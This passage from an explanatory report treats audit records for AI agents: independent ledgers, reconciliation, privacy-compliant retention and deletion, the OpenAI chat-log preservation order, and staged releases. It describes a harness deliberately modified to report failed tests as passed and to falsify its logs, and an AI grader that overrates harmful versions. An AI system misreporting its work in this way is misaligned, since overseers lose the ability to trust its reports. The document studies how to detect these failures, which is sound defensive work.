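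One experiment shows why the ledger needs both boundaries. Researchers modified a harness so that it reported failed tests as passed, both in its log and to the model. The model side of the ledger therefore recorded the same false result as the harness's log. The environment side recorded the test program's exit code, which indicates success or failure. This exposed the false report in all 11 runs that contained one and raised no alarm on 14 normal runs.

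### How well the comparison worked

| Test | False or missing entries found | Genuine logs flagged by the reverse check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| aider, modified to falsify its log | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Five harnesses with DeepSeek V4 Pro | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Three harnesses with GPT-5.5 | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses with GPT-5.5 | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The 109 were 43 of the 44 omissions, all 28 rewrites and 38 of the 43 inventions. The false-alarm figure in that row is too low, because the researchers wrote some of the exemptions after seeing the logs. With only the exemptions they had set beforehand, the reverse check flagged 37 of the 115 genuine logs. Most of these were harmless cases in which a run's final tool output never went back to the model.

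For the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers therefore fixed every rule and exemption before the first run, which makes the results of 64 of 66 and 0 of 84 much more convincing. The comparison from ledger to log also raised findings on 15 of those 84 logs, but these were correct because SWE-agent had dropped tool calls. To make sure that the reverse check wasn't too lenient, they compared 199 genuine logs with the ledger of a different task, and the check flagged all of them.

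A ledger at these boundaries still can't detect everything. If the harness rewrites the last tool output of a run, the model side has nothing to compare it with, and the environment side has only the exit code. The reverse check doesn't cover the prompts that the harness writes. An attacker who knows the rules can look for gaps in them, so the rules need testing and repair like any other security software. All the tasks were programming jobs of at most seven minutes, and nobody has shown comparable results for agents that handle email or job applications over weeks.

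A match between log and ledger also establishes only that the model wrote a sentence, not that the sentence is true.

### Why a log can't prove its own completeness

Zhao and colleagues prove that no amount of care with the harness's log can replace an outside record. Take the claim that a person approved every email the office agent sent to outsiders on Monday, and consider two possible histories:

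| | What happened | What the log contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| History 1 | The agent sent two emails, both with approval | Two emails, both with approval |
| History 2 | The agent sent the same two emails and a third without approval | Two emails, both with approval |

The claim is true in the first history and false in the second, but the log is the same in both. An auditor who reads only the log must therefore reach the same verdict in each case. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" in the first, so the only verdict that is never wrong is "undecidable". Zhao and colleagues call this the same-records lemma.

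The proof relies on a simple model in which the team that runs the agent writes the agent's log and may sign it. The team can leave out an action but never logs one that didn't happen. An independent writer, such as a mail gateway that another team runs, accurately records whatever passes through it, and the agent's team can't alter or forge that record. Another assumption is that if an independent server records an approval from someone's account, the account's owner gave it.

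Three corollaries follow:

- **Coverage.** If an unapproved email could always have gone out without changing any independent record, no sound method can conclude that the claim is supported.
- **Authorisation.** If only the agent's team recorded an approval, there is another possible history with the same records in which nobody gave it. The same applies if the independent record leaves out a detail that the approval had to cover, such as the recipient.
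- **Integrity.** Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints of the log don't help, because an email that never entered the log changes none of them.

Refuting the claim is much easier, because one unapproved email is enough, even if the records of a hundred others are lost. But the auditor has to show that nobody approved that email, which requires a complete record of approvals for the period in which someone could have given one. If the approval server lost an hour of data, an email from that hour may have been approved even though no record survives.

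The mathematics is simple, and the result depends on the assumptions. The assumption that the team never logs an action that didn't happen is generous, given how easily Dai and colleagues made a harness log such actions. The impossibility result still holds without this assumption, because dropping it only adds possible histories. A refutation would then have to rest on the independent record of the email, not on the team's own entry.

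The conditions are also necessary but not sufficient. A gateway that records every email passing through it can't support the claim if the agent has another way to send one. The argument is about certainty, and Zhao and colleagues leave sampling aside. If an auditor checks 200 random deliveries from the gateway and finds them all in the log, that is good evidence, though not proof, that the log is fairly complete.

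### A routine reconciliation

Zhao and colleagues recommend that each deployment name a second writer for every class of consequential action and routinely reconcile the two records. For the office agent's emails, the procedure could be:

1. Choose the class of actions, here all emails to outsiders, and a second writer that every one of them must pass, here the mail gateway.
2. Block other routes, so that the agent can't send mail without the gateway.
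3. Give each email an identifier that appears in both records, and decide beforehand which fields must match and which differences are harmless.
4. Export both records for the same period, allowing a few minutes at each end for entries that arrive late.
5. Look for each gateway entry in the agent's log, then for each log entry in the gateway's record.
6. Investigate everything that doesn't match, and add the result to the audit trail.
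7. Occasionally delete an entry from a copy of the log and run the comparison on it, to make sure that it raises an alarm.

On Monday the log has three emails, and its hash chain is valid. The gateway has four (the values are invented):

| Time at gateway | Recipient | Identifier | Entry in the agent's log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 09:12 | lee@example.net | m-31 | Yes |
| 10:40 | kim@example.org | m-32 | Yes |
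| 13:05 | lee@example.net | m-33 | Yes |
| 15:26 | obi@example.com | None | No |

Zhao and colleagues, who use a similar case, give three possible explanations for the extra email. The agent may have sent it by a route the harness doesn't log, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the agent's mail account. Until the operator knows which explanation is right, the email neither refutes nor supports the claim about approvals, even if the approval server has no approval for it.

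A record of which program connected to the gateway would probably show whether the email disproves the claim. If an employee's ordinary mail program connected, the email is outside the claim, and the company should stop sharing the account. If the agent connected, and the approval server's record for the day is complete and contains no matching approval, the claim is false. The gateway should record the connecting program from the start, because nobody can add this information later.

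If an email instead appears in the log but not at the gateway, the harness may have created a false entry. More often, the email will have failed before it reached the gateway.

The second record also makes it possible to measure completeness. Nian and colleagues define an action coverage rate, the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. If the agent sent all four emails, Monday's rate is 75%. SWE-agent's rate for tool calls with GPT-5.5 was 375 of 412, or 91%. The harness's log isn't enough to calculate either figure, because it doesn't contain the total. Nian and colleagues also define record fidelity, the share of necessary fields that survive for each logged action. A company that compares only the number of emails could reach 100% coverage with the wrong recipient in every entry, so the comparison should include the necessary fields.

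### When the second record has gaps too

A gateway is also software and can lose log entries. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, notes that Open Policy Agent, a common program for checking requests against rules, holds its decision log in memory before uploading it and drops the oldest entries when the buffer is full. An operator who relied on such a log might wrongly conclude that the harness had invented events whose entries the gateway had dropped.

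Shaw tested a stricter design called Oathpost, which decides whether each tool call may proceed and stores the decision before returning it. If Oathpost can't store the decision, it doesn't return one, and the client program either refuses the call or lets it run and writes a marker for the gap. Shaw tried 13 ways of crashing, freezing, slowing or disconnecting Oathpost and the software it relies on, then compared the decisions that clients had received with the log. In 70 runs with 155,946 requests, every decision that a client had received was in the log.

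Shaw also ran a weaker version, in which the database confirmed entries before they were safely on disk. Crashes then destroyed the records of seven decisions over five runs, but every hash chain was still valid.

The stricter design has drawbacks. The log contained 287 decisions that no client received, and another 4,548 answers arrived after the client's two-second deadline. An entry that allows an email therefore doesn't show that the email went out, so a reconciliation should use the record of deliveries as well as the record of permissions. On Shaw's laptop, one customer could get about 58 decisions a second before the slowest 1% took more than half a second, which is ample for an office agent but not for every service. By default, Oathpost also lets calls run when no decision arrives, so an operator who wants the strict behaviour has to select it.

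If both records lose entries, some actions may be in neither. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, estimates their number with capture-recapture, a statistical method that biologists use to count wild animals. It compares what the logs contain with the end state, meaning the changes and sent messages that are still visible after the run. Suppose 60 actions appear in both, 20 only in the logs and 15 only in the end state. The estimate is:

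```
missing = (only in logs × only in end state) / in both
        = (20 × 15) / 60
        = 5
```

The logs recorded 60 of the 75 actions visible in the end state, or 80%. If they also recorded 80% of all actions, the 80 actions they recorded imply a total of 100. The logs and the end state together show 95, so five would be missing from both.

Theodoro tested this by replaying recorded agent sessions and shutting down the programs that forward the logs for 15 to 45 seconds per run. On average, about 7% of the actions, or 23 per run, were missing from every record. The method's 95% range contained the true total in 269 of 277 runs, and its best estimate was typically off by about four actions. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs, mostly because the laptop went to sleep or slowed down on battery power. Counting them all as failures would lower the success rate from 97% to 90%.

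The end state was essential. With only the two ordinary logs, the range contained the true total in 10 of the 277 runs, because the same outage had hit both. The method can also fail without warning. In one simulation, the logs lost slightly more of the actions that the end state couldn't reveal, and the range was right only 19% of the time. Theodoro therefore gives six conditions, which someone has to check in the system's design because the estimate itself won't reveal a problem:

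- there is no single trusted counter that already numbers every action;
- exact identifiers link the entries for the same action, since matching by similar content produces false matches;
- at least two logs list every action separately, including each action inside a script, and don't lose a whole script at once;
- one record is of a different kind, such as the end state;
- that record reveals the actions that the logs lose together as often as it reveals the others;
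- the calculation allows for outages that remove many entries in a row.

The company could learn from an estimate of this kind that its logs missed about five actions last week, but not which five or whether anyone had approved them. The estimate can disprove a claim that the log is complete, and an operator can use it to decide how much to spend on better logging. It doesn't protect against someone who deliberately hides actions, a case Theodoro didn't test in the live experiment.

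### Storage, privacy and dependence on others

The second writer adds little overhead. In the GPT-5.5 runs of Dai and colleagues, the ledger needed to hold only 1.08 times as much data as the harness's logs, and most of that was a copy of those logs. Their software stored 2.78 times as much, because two harnesses rewrite their whole log at every step and the software kept every version. The logging proxy added about one millisecond to each model call. Writing the comparison rules and investigating the mismatches will probably cost more than the storage.

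Privacy is the more serious drawback. A ledger of all model traffic contains every customer record and job application that the agent read, so adding one gives a company a second collection of sensitive data to protect and eventually delete. Zhao and colleagues recommend that the second record contain only the fields that the check needs, with limits on access and retention. For external emails, these could be the identifier, time, recipient, connecting program and a fingerprint of each attachment. Such a record would reveal a missing email but not a rewritten sentence in the model's reply. This seems a reasonable compromise for most companies, with full model traffic kept only for agents whose mistakes could do serious harm.

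It also matters who the second writer is independent of. A gateway run by the company's own IT department is a good check on the harness and the team behind it, but a customer who suspects the whole company would still have to trust that department. The researchers' ledger has the same weakness, since whoever operates it could rewrite it.

The model provider's stored copies of model calls can serve as an outside check on the ledger. Dai and colleagues retrieved copies of all 708 calls in the main GPT-5.5 test, and every copy was identical to the ledger's. But in the later runs with two other harnesses, the provider returned only 426 of 584 calls. This check depends on what the provider chooses to store and for how long, and it is not available to a company that runs a model on its own machines.

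The provider's copies also cover only what the model received and wrote. They can show that the model output a request to email Lee, but not that the email was sent. To show that, the company would need an outside mail service's delivery record or the copy in Lee's inbox.

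## Keeping, disclosing and deleting the records

A complete log is also a large collection of personal data. The hiring agent's log contains names, scores and perhaps whole applications, and a second writer may hold copies. The AI Act requires the software firm and the employer to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, limits what they may keep and for how long.

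The GDPR's duties fall mainly on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A controller may use only the data it needs for a stated purpose (minimisation) and may keep them in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires (storage limitation). In many circumstances, such as when it no longer needs the data, it must also delete them if the person they describe asks (erasure).

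### Choosing a retention period

For the first six months, the GDPR and the AI Act are mostly compatible. Under Article 17 of the GDPR, the right to erasure does not apply where EU or national law obliges the controller to keep the data, or where the controller needs them for a legal claim. If an applicant whom the agent rejected on 1 March 2028 asks the employer in April to delete everything, the employer can normally keep the log entries that the AI Act requires.

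The exception covers only data that the duty requires. Article 12 of the AI Act is vague about which fields must be logged, which gives the employer some leeway. But it would be hard to argue that a model's inference about an applicant's health must be kept just because the harness logged it.

After six months, the employer needs its own reason to keep the records, usually defence against a discrimination claim. In Germany, a rejected applicant generally has two months to claim compensation from the employer in writing and three more to sue. That adds up to five months at most, so keeping the records for six is enough. In France, the limit is generally five years from when the discrimination comes to light, which could justify keeping some entries much longer.

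Different parts of the record can have different periods. A German employer might choose these:

| Part of the record | Period | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score, version, time, approval and applicant's identifier | 6 months | AI Act minimum and possible claims |
| Application text, stored outside the log | 6 months | Possible claims |
| The model's written reasoning | 30 days | Finding faults |
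| Scores with age band and sex, without names | 3 years | Finding bias over several hiring rounds |

Detecting bias takes scores and age bands, not names, though in a round with only four applicants an age band may identify someone anyway.

The GDPR requires controllers to tell people the retention period, or the criteria for setting it, and normally to list the intended time limits in their internal records. The employer therefore has to record its reasons before anyone complains. A sensible schedule also states who can extend a period and which event starts it, because "six months" could run from the score, the rejection or the end of the hiring round.

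American financial firms have less guidance. *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports an industry panel's view that neither the Securities and Exchange Commission nor FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, has set retention rules specifically for AI. Firms must therefore follow the older rules on business records. In the law firm podcast *AI compliance*, Diana, Craparo and colleagues (2026) say these rules fairly clearly cover a chatbot's exchanges with customers, but a draft that an employee edits and saves elsewhere may not be a record. They mention that some firms keep conversations with internal assistants for longer in case a regulator later wants them. That reason alone would be weak under the EU's storage limitation principle.

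### Deleting from a log that nobody can edit

A hash chain makes a lawful deletion look like forgery, because a log with a name blanked out no longer matches the auditor's checkpoint.

The usual solution is to keep the content out of the chain. In the recorder that Bindschaedler and colleagues built, the chain contains short event records, each with an event number, a time, the tool's name and a fingerprint of the content. The content is kept in a separate store and can be encrypted. When erasure is due, the operator destroys the key, which leaves the chain intact because nothing in it changes.

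Destroying the key makes all the encrypted copies of the content file unreadable at once, including any in backups, at a cloud host or in write-once storage that nobody can clear early. Deleting only the file would leave those copies in place. Destroying the key doesn't affect copies that someone has already decrypted, such as an extract in an auditor's files, so the operator has to track those separately.

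It matters how the software makes the keys. The recorder calculates them in two steps, using a one-way function:

```
batch key = derive(master secret, batch number)
event key = derive(batch key, event number)
```

Destroying one event key achieves nothing, because anyone with the batch key can calculate it again. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore require the operator to destroy or re-encrypt the key material for the batch. But as long as the master secret exists, anyone who has it can recalculate the batch key with the first formula.

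A batch of 100 events will also often involve several people, and the employer may have to erase one applicant's data while keeping another's. A separate random key for each applicant is probably better for an operator that expects erasure requests. At 32 bytes each, the keys for 900 applicants take up less than 29 kilobytes. The keys need a backup, since losing one destroys a record the employer may have to keep, but the operator must be able to delete keys from the backup too.

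An employer that expects a lawsuit could also hide misconduct by destroying the key to an embarrassing entry and calling it routine privacy compliance. The audit trail should therefore record when each erasure happened, which entries it affected, who was responsible and which rule required it, so that reviewers can spot, for example, an erasure made four months ahead of schedule.

Correcting data is easier than erasing it. If an applicant shows that the log contains the wrong date of birth, the operator can add a correction that refers to the old entry, much as Racioppi proposes for approvals granted after the event. Readers then need to see both entries together, or they may rely on the wrong one.

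### Whether the remaining fingerprint is personal data

If the employer deletes the name "lee" but keeps its toy fingerprint, 866, anyone with a list of applicants can hash every name on it and find the match. A real hash function has the same weakness when there are few possible inputs. There are a billion possible nine-digit phone numbers, and a modern graphics card can hash them all with SHA-256 in about a second.

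The defence is to hash the data together with a salt, which is a secret random number. In the toy function, the software can start from the salt instead of zero, and a salt of 507 then turns "lee" into 937. Once the employer has destroyed the salt, a guesser can't tell whether 937 came from "lee" with salt 507 or from "leo" with salt 217. Real salts are long enough that nobody can try them all.

Bindschaedler and colleagues hash the unencrypted content and don't mention a salt. Without one, someone might be able to guess a short approval record with a known time and two possible verdicts, and confirm the guess against the hash, even after the operator has destroyed the encryption key. A long email would be practically impossible to guess in full. An operator who copies their design should add a salt to each event's content before hashing it, and destroy the salt together with the key. Racioppi's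 proposal to log fingerprints of sensitive tool arguments, as a form of minimisation, needs the same precaution.

Data protection authorities have been cautious about hashes. In a 2014 opinion, the EU's national authorities jointly classed hashing as pseudonymisation, which replaces a person's details with a code but leaves the data personal, partly because hashes are open to guessing attacks. In 2018 the French authority, CNIL, was more favourable to hashes made with a secret key. It thought deleting the key came close to erasure, but did not declare the two legally equivalent. In April 2025 the European Data Protection Board, which now coordinates the national authorities, published draft guidelines on blockchains for consultation. The draft advises against storing personal data on a chain where this conflicts with data protection principles, and favours designs in which deleting the data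 held off the chain leaves the chain's contents anonymous.

Whether data are personal can also depend on who holds them. In September 2025, in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data for everyone. The test is whether the holder has means of identifying the person that it could reasonably be expected to use. A timestamping authority that receives only the fingerprint of a whole batch probably has no such means, but the employer does, because it still has the applications.

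A cautious operator should treat each fingerprint as personal data until it has destroyed the content, the key and the salt. Even then, the rest of the event record may identify someone. For example, if the chain still shows that the agent sent an email at 10:15, and the mail server's log shows that the only email at 10:15 went to Lee, the entry can be linked to Lee. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and how easily someone can link the remaining metadata to a person.

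### Showing an auditor three events out of a thousand

Separate keys also let an operator disclose part of a log. Suppose an auditor investigates three of the office agent's last thousand events. For each of them, the operator sends:

- the event record from the chain, which includes the content's fingerprint;
- the encrypted content and the key for that event alone;
- a Merkle proof, here seven hashes, that connects the record to its batch of 100;
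- the details needed to find the matching checkpoint outside the company.

The auditor decrypts the content, hashes it and compares the result with the fingerprint in the event record, then follows the proof to the checkpoint. If everything matches, the auditor knows the operator committed to exactly this content before the checkpoint. The other 997 events remain unreadable, because nobody can derive the batch key from an event key.

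The auditor should choose the three events, because an operator could show three emails with approvals and leave out a fourth without one. To choose sensibly, the auditor needs the list of all thousand event records with their times and tool names, which reveals something about the other events but not their content.

The protection also depends on the operator's cooperation, as Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge. If a court orders the company to hand over a batch key, the recipient can calculate the keys to all 100 events in that batch. If the three events are in three different batches, the three batch keys open 300 events. A recipient with the master secret can open all thousand events.

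Random keys for each event would remove this shortcut, but a court could order the company to produce all the keys, or the decrypted log. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs as future work. These could show that an event complied with a policy without revealing the event's content, but they would help only if the court accepted a proof in place of the record.

### The court order over OpenAI's chat logs

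The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had copied millions of its articles to train its models. Other news publishers brought similar cases. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's output logs, the stored conversations with users, to find out how often it reproduced their articles. But OpenAI's policy was to remove deleted chats from its systems within 30 days.

In the US, a party that reasonably expects a lawsuit must stop routine deletion of relevant records, a step known as a litigation hold. In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to keep everything and asked whether it could separate or anonymise chats that users wanted deleted. On 13 May, after OpenAI had not said whether it would do so, Wang's *Order* (2025) directed it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied even where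 a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

OpenAI (2025) objected the next day that the order forced it to disregard legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people. On 16 May, Wang refused to reconsider. On 26 June, the district judge, Sidney Stein, also rejected OpenAI's challenge. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

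The order did not affect all customers equally. Lightcap (2025), in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands*, OpenAI's public account of the dispute, sets out the scope:

| Product | Normal retention | Under the order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | Deleted chats go within 30 days | Kept |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | The customer's administrators decide, and deleted chats go within 30 days | Not covered |
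| API (access for other companies' software) | OpenAI removes inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days | Kept |
| API with zero data retention | OpenAI stores nothing | Nothing to keep |

If the hiring agent had sent applications to OpenAI through the ordinary API that summer, OpenAI would have kept them past the usual 30 days, even though neither the employer nor the applicants were parties to the case. A promise to applicants that their applications would be deleted within a month would have been false.

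European data raised a further problem because the GDPR's exception for legal obligations covers duties under EU or national law, not an American court order, although the separate exception for legal claims may apply. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the duty to keep new data on 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to a list of internet domains, mostly news sites, wherever their users were.

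On 7 November 2025 Wang also ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. These came from a sample covering December 2022 to November 2024, not from the chats OpenAI had set aside under the May order. OpenAI had offered to search for conversations involving the publishers' work and produce only those. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Wang rejected this offer and that Stein upheld the decision on 5 January 2026. The same objection applies to selective disclosure when the side that holds the records also chooses which to disclose.

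Anonymising the logs caused another dispute. According to the publishers' later request for sanctions (News Plaintiffs, 2026), OpenAI's first version of the sample had more than 19 billion redactions, and Wang called it "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January 2026. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

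The sanctions request, dated 9 July 2026, contains allegations that no court has confirmed. The publishers say that OpenAI kept deleting logs after the May 2025 order, and that it had to replace over a million conversations in the sample because they no longer existed. They also say it compressed tens of billions of others so that nobody could search them. They want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to tell the jury about the deletions. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). The request still appears to be undecided. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported on 2 November 2026 that the parties were also awaiting a ruling on the main copyright question.

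An operator needs a way to place a hold on selected records, suspending their deletion, before a court asks for one. If records are deleted by destroying their encryption keys, the hold has to preserve the keys as well as the files. The audit trail should record who imposed the hold, which records it covers and when someone will review it, so that a temporary hold doesn't become permanent.

### Who holds the logs

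Suppose the hiring agent runs on the software firm's account with a cloud host and sends each application to another company's model. The firm has the agent's log, the host has the disks, the model supplier may have copies of the requests, and the employer has the recruiters' approvals in its personnel system. Each may be able to delete records that the others need.

Physical possession of logs doesn't settle who legally controls them. The publishers report that OpenAI denied having possession, custody or control of the logs of ChatGPT Enterprise customers, whose administrators set the retention period. OpenAI took this position in an American case, and control may be interpreted differently under the AI Act, but a contract that lets the employer set the retention period would strengthen the argument that the employer controls the logs.

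Under the GDPR, the cloud host will usually be a processor, a company that handles data on a controller's behalf. Article 28 requires a contract under which the processor acts only on documented instructions and deletes or returns the data when the service ends. The software firm is probably a processor when it stores logs for the employer, but a controller when it uses the same logs for its own post-market monitoring. It needs its own legal basis and retention period for that monitoring.

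The default settings may not meet the AI Act's requirements either. An API log that is deleted after 30 days can't serve as a six-month record, so the firm has to keep its own copy. It can then choose zero data retention at the model supplier, which reduces the risk that its data will be held for someone else's lawsuit, but leaves the firm without the supplier's copies as an outside check on its own log.

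The contracts between these companies should settle at least:

- which copy is the official record, and how long each company keeps its own;
- who holds the encryption keys, and who may order their destruction;
- how quickly an erasure request reaches every copy, including backups and the second writer's records;
- who must tell whom about a court order or an authority's request, unless the law forbids it;
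- who answers an authority that asks for logs, and within how many days;
- what each company hands over if the contract ends or the supplier goes bankrupt.

For the last item, the employer should ask for the keys, salts and Merkle proofs along with the log, and for the entries in exactly the form that the software hashed. Without the keys, the employer can't read the encrypted content.

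## Releasing a system in stages

Operators also use their records to decide whether a new version is ready for more users. Suppose the software firm that sells the office agent handles a million requests a day and wants to replace version 2.4 with 2.5. If it releases 2.5 in stages, each stage can reveal different faults.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What to record | Who may stop it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
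| Offline tests | Failures on cases the firm has thought of | The exact version, test cases, grading method, thresholds and results | Whoever is responsible for a required check |
| Shadow deployment | Differences from the old version on real inputs | Both versions' outputs and the tool calls the new one proposed | The release manager or the privacy officer |
| Canary release | Frequent faults in real use | Who received which version, start and end, results and alerts | The engineer on duty, or software when results pass a fixed limit |
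| Widening shares | Rarer harms, and faults that appear only under load | Each new share, who approved it and on what evidence | The same, plus whoever must approve the next share |
| Full release | Slow harms and problems for unusual users | The date, known problems and how long the old version stays available | The same, and sometimes a government |

The firm should fill in the last column before the release starts. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) calls for every canary release to have an explicit stop condition and someone with explicit authority to stop it. It makes sense to let one engineer stop a release alone but to require a second person's approval to widen it, because an engineer who needs several managers' approval to stop a release at night will probably wait until morning.

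### Offline tests and shadow deployment

Offline tests run the new version on prepared cases, without users. They can focus on dangerous situations, such as a customer record that contains hidden instructions. They are much weaker at finding rare problems that nobody has thought of. A test of 2,000 typical requests has only an 18% chance of including a harm that occurs once in 10,000 requests.

The grading can also be wrong, especially if another AI model does it. Lonkar simulated harmful versions that lowered the true score by 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a grader that overrated new versions by 0.25, so the harmful versions looked like improvements. A release rule that relied on the grader's scores let at least one harmful version through in 2,997 of 3,000 campaigns. A second rule, which first measured the grader's bias against a more reliable reference, let none through. But it also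 held back about a third of the good versions when it used 5,000 cases for the test and another 5,000 to measure the bias. These results follow almost directly from the numbers Lonkar chose, so they illustrate the danger but don't show how common it is.

Test cases also stop giving independent evidence if developers read the failures and adjust the agent's instructions until it passes. Lonkar requires the firm to freeze the version before testing it on fresh cases. The audit trail should therefore record who saw the results and when.

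In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested shadow deployment on a simulated robot arm over six rounds of upgrades. In shadow deployment, the new version runs alongside the old one, but only the old version's outputs take effect. This revealed 40% of the regressions that isolated tests had missed. When the researchers used all their checks, no unsafe version became active. When each new version simply replaced the old one, unsafe activations reached 60% by the final round. The checks also reduced the share of tasks the arm completed from 72.9% to 67.4%.

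An office agent is harder to run in a shadow deployment. The harness has to let 2.5 look things up but intercept the emails it tries to send. After the first intercepted email, the rest of the task depends on guessing what the recipient would have replied, so the comparison is most informative up to the first action that would have changed something. A shadow deployment also roughly doubles the cost of running the model and creates a second set of outputs about real people, which needs its own retention period.

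For an agent that changes records or contacts outsiders, Lonkar suggests a shadow mode or an approval-gated mode, in which a person approves each action, instead of an ordinary canary release. For an agent that only summarises documents, a release to a small share of real traffic may be enough.

### Setting up a canary

A canary can be small in several ways. Lonkar lists limits on the share of requests, the users, the kinds of tools, the number of tool calls, the data the agent may read, its running time and its budget. Version 2.5 might start with 1% of conversations and permission to email only colleagues. The entry in the audit trail could look like this (the values are invented):

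```
type=CanaryStart   2026-11-30T09:00:00Z   approved_by=t.varga
new         office-agent 2.5 (#77c3)
old         office-agent 2.4 (#5d10)
share       1% of conversations, chosen at random
limits      internal recipients only, 5 tool calls per task
stop if     any customer record reaches the wrong person,
            or the policy check blocks over 8 emails in 1,000
may stop    engineer on duty, alone
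```

The closing entry should add the number of requests, the results, any alerts, the reason for any rollback and what the firm did to repair any damage. The new version must not change during the canary. If it rewrote its own instructions, for example, the results would apply to a version that no longer exists.

Assigning whole conversations to a version, rather than single requests, prevents users from switching versions halfway through a task. But requests from the same customer tend to go wrong together, so 30,000 requests from 300 customers are weaker evidence than 30,000 from separate customers. The calculations below assume independent requests, so they are somewhat optimistic.

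### How many requests it takes to find a harm

A 1% canary on a million requests a day receives 10,000 of them. If version 2.5 causes a certain harm once in 10,000 requests, the chance of at least one case on the first day is:

```
1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 = 0.63
```

One case is the average, but on about 37% of first days there would be none. To have a 95% chance of at least one case, the canary needs n requests, where:

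```
(1 − 1/10,000)^n = 0.05
n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1/10,000) ≈ 30,000
```

This takes three days. By the same calculation, if the firm sees no harm in n requests, it can be 95% confident that the true rate of harm is below about 3/n, here 3 in 30,000.

These are the chances that the harm occurs, and the chance that anyone notices it can be lower. If only one in five people who receive a bad email complain, the canary needs about 150,000 requests, or 15 days, for a 95% chance of at least one complaint.

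It takes much longer to find out whether the new version is worse than the old one. Suppose 2.4 causes the harm once in 10,000 requests and 2.5 does so twice. The usual approximation for the number of requests each version needs is:

```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²
  ≈ 7.85 × 0.0003 / 0.0001²
  ≈ 235,000
```

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test (a test for a difference in either direction), and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling (its power). At 10,000 requests a day, the canary must run for about 24 days.

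The firm can shorten this by comparing the canary with all 990,000 requests that 2.4 handles each day, which give an almost exact figure for the old rate. It then needs only about 120,000 canary requests, which take 12 days. At the old rate, the firm would expect 12 cases in that time. The chance of 20 or more cases is about 2% if 2.5 is no worse than 2.4, and about 82% if it is twice as harmful.

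A larger share is the other way to get an answer sooner:

| Share on the new version | Time for a 95% chance of one case | Time to detect a doubling, with equal samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 3 days | 24 days |
| 5% | 14 hours | 5 days |
| 25% | 3 hours | 1 day |

The number of requests in each column is the same whatever the share, so a doubled rate would cause about 47 cases in every row before the longer test ended. A small share therefore doesn't reduce the damage from a rare harm that takes hundreds of thousands of requests to detect. It does limit the damage from frequent faults. If 2.5 fails on one request in ten and an engineer needs an hour to notice and stop it, a 1% canary causes about 42 failures and a full release about 4,200. This is a good reason to start at 1% for a day or two and then widen the share in steps.

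Small operators can't rely on these statistics. If a company's agent sends 200 emails a day, a 1% canary would handle only two daily and take about 41 years to reach 30,000 emails. The company is better off reading every email the new version drafts for the first few weeks.

### Why daily checks need a different test

No sensible firm would wait 24 days before looking at the results, but looking every day changes what a test result means. Take a common measure, such as the share of drafts that employees reject, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. The 5% applies to one test on a sample whose size the firm fixed beforehand. If the firm runs the test every day for 24 days and stops at the first alarm, the chance of a false alarm rises to about one in four, even if the two versions are identical. Each look gives random variation another chance to cross the threshold. (Separate data every day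 would give 71%. The figure is lower because each day's total includes the earlier data.)

Sequential tests allow for repeated looks at the data. In a group-sequential design, the firm plans the looks in advance and divides the 5% false-positive risk among them, which statisticians call alpha spending. The simplest division gives each of 24 looks about 0.2%. Divisions that account for the overlap in data between looks need fewer requests. A confidence sequence gives a range for the true difference that stays valid however often anyone looks, but the range is wider than an ordinary confidence interval.

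Lonkar also accepts fixed operational limits, which need no test. If one customer record reaches the wrong person, the firm can stop the release without proving that the rate of such errors has increased.

A needless rollback delays the firm by a few days, but widening the release too early can do greater harm to its customers. Someone can easily make this second mistake by reading "no significant difference" as "no difference". After three days, a version twice as harmful as the old one would produce six cases on average, but it has a 15% chance of producing three or fewer, and the old version would produce three on average. Lonkar therefore treats "inconclusive" as a separate outcome from acceptance and rejection. The firm keeps the old version unless it accepts the new one, and the log should record whether the evidence was against the new version or merely insufficient.

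### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

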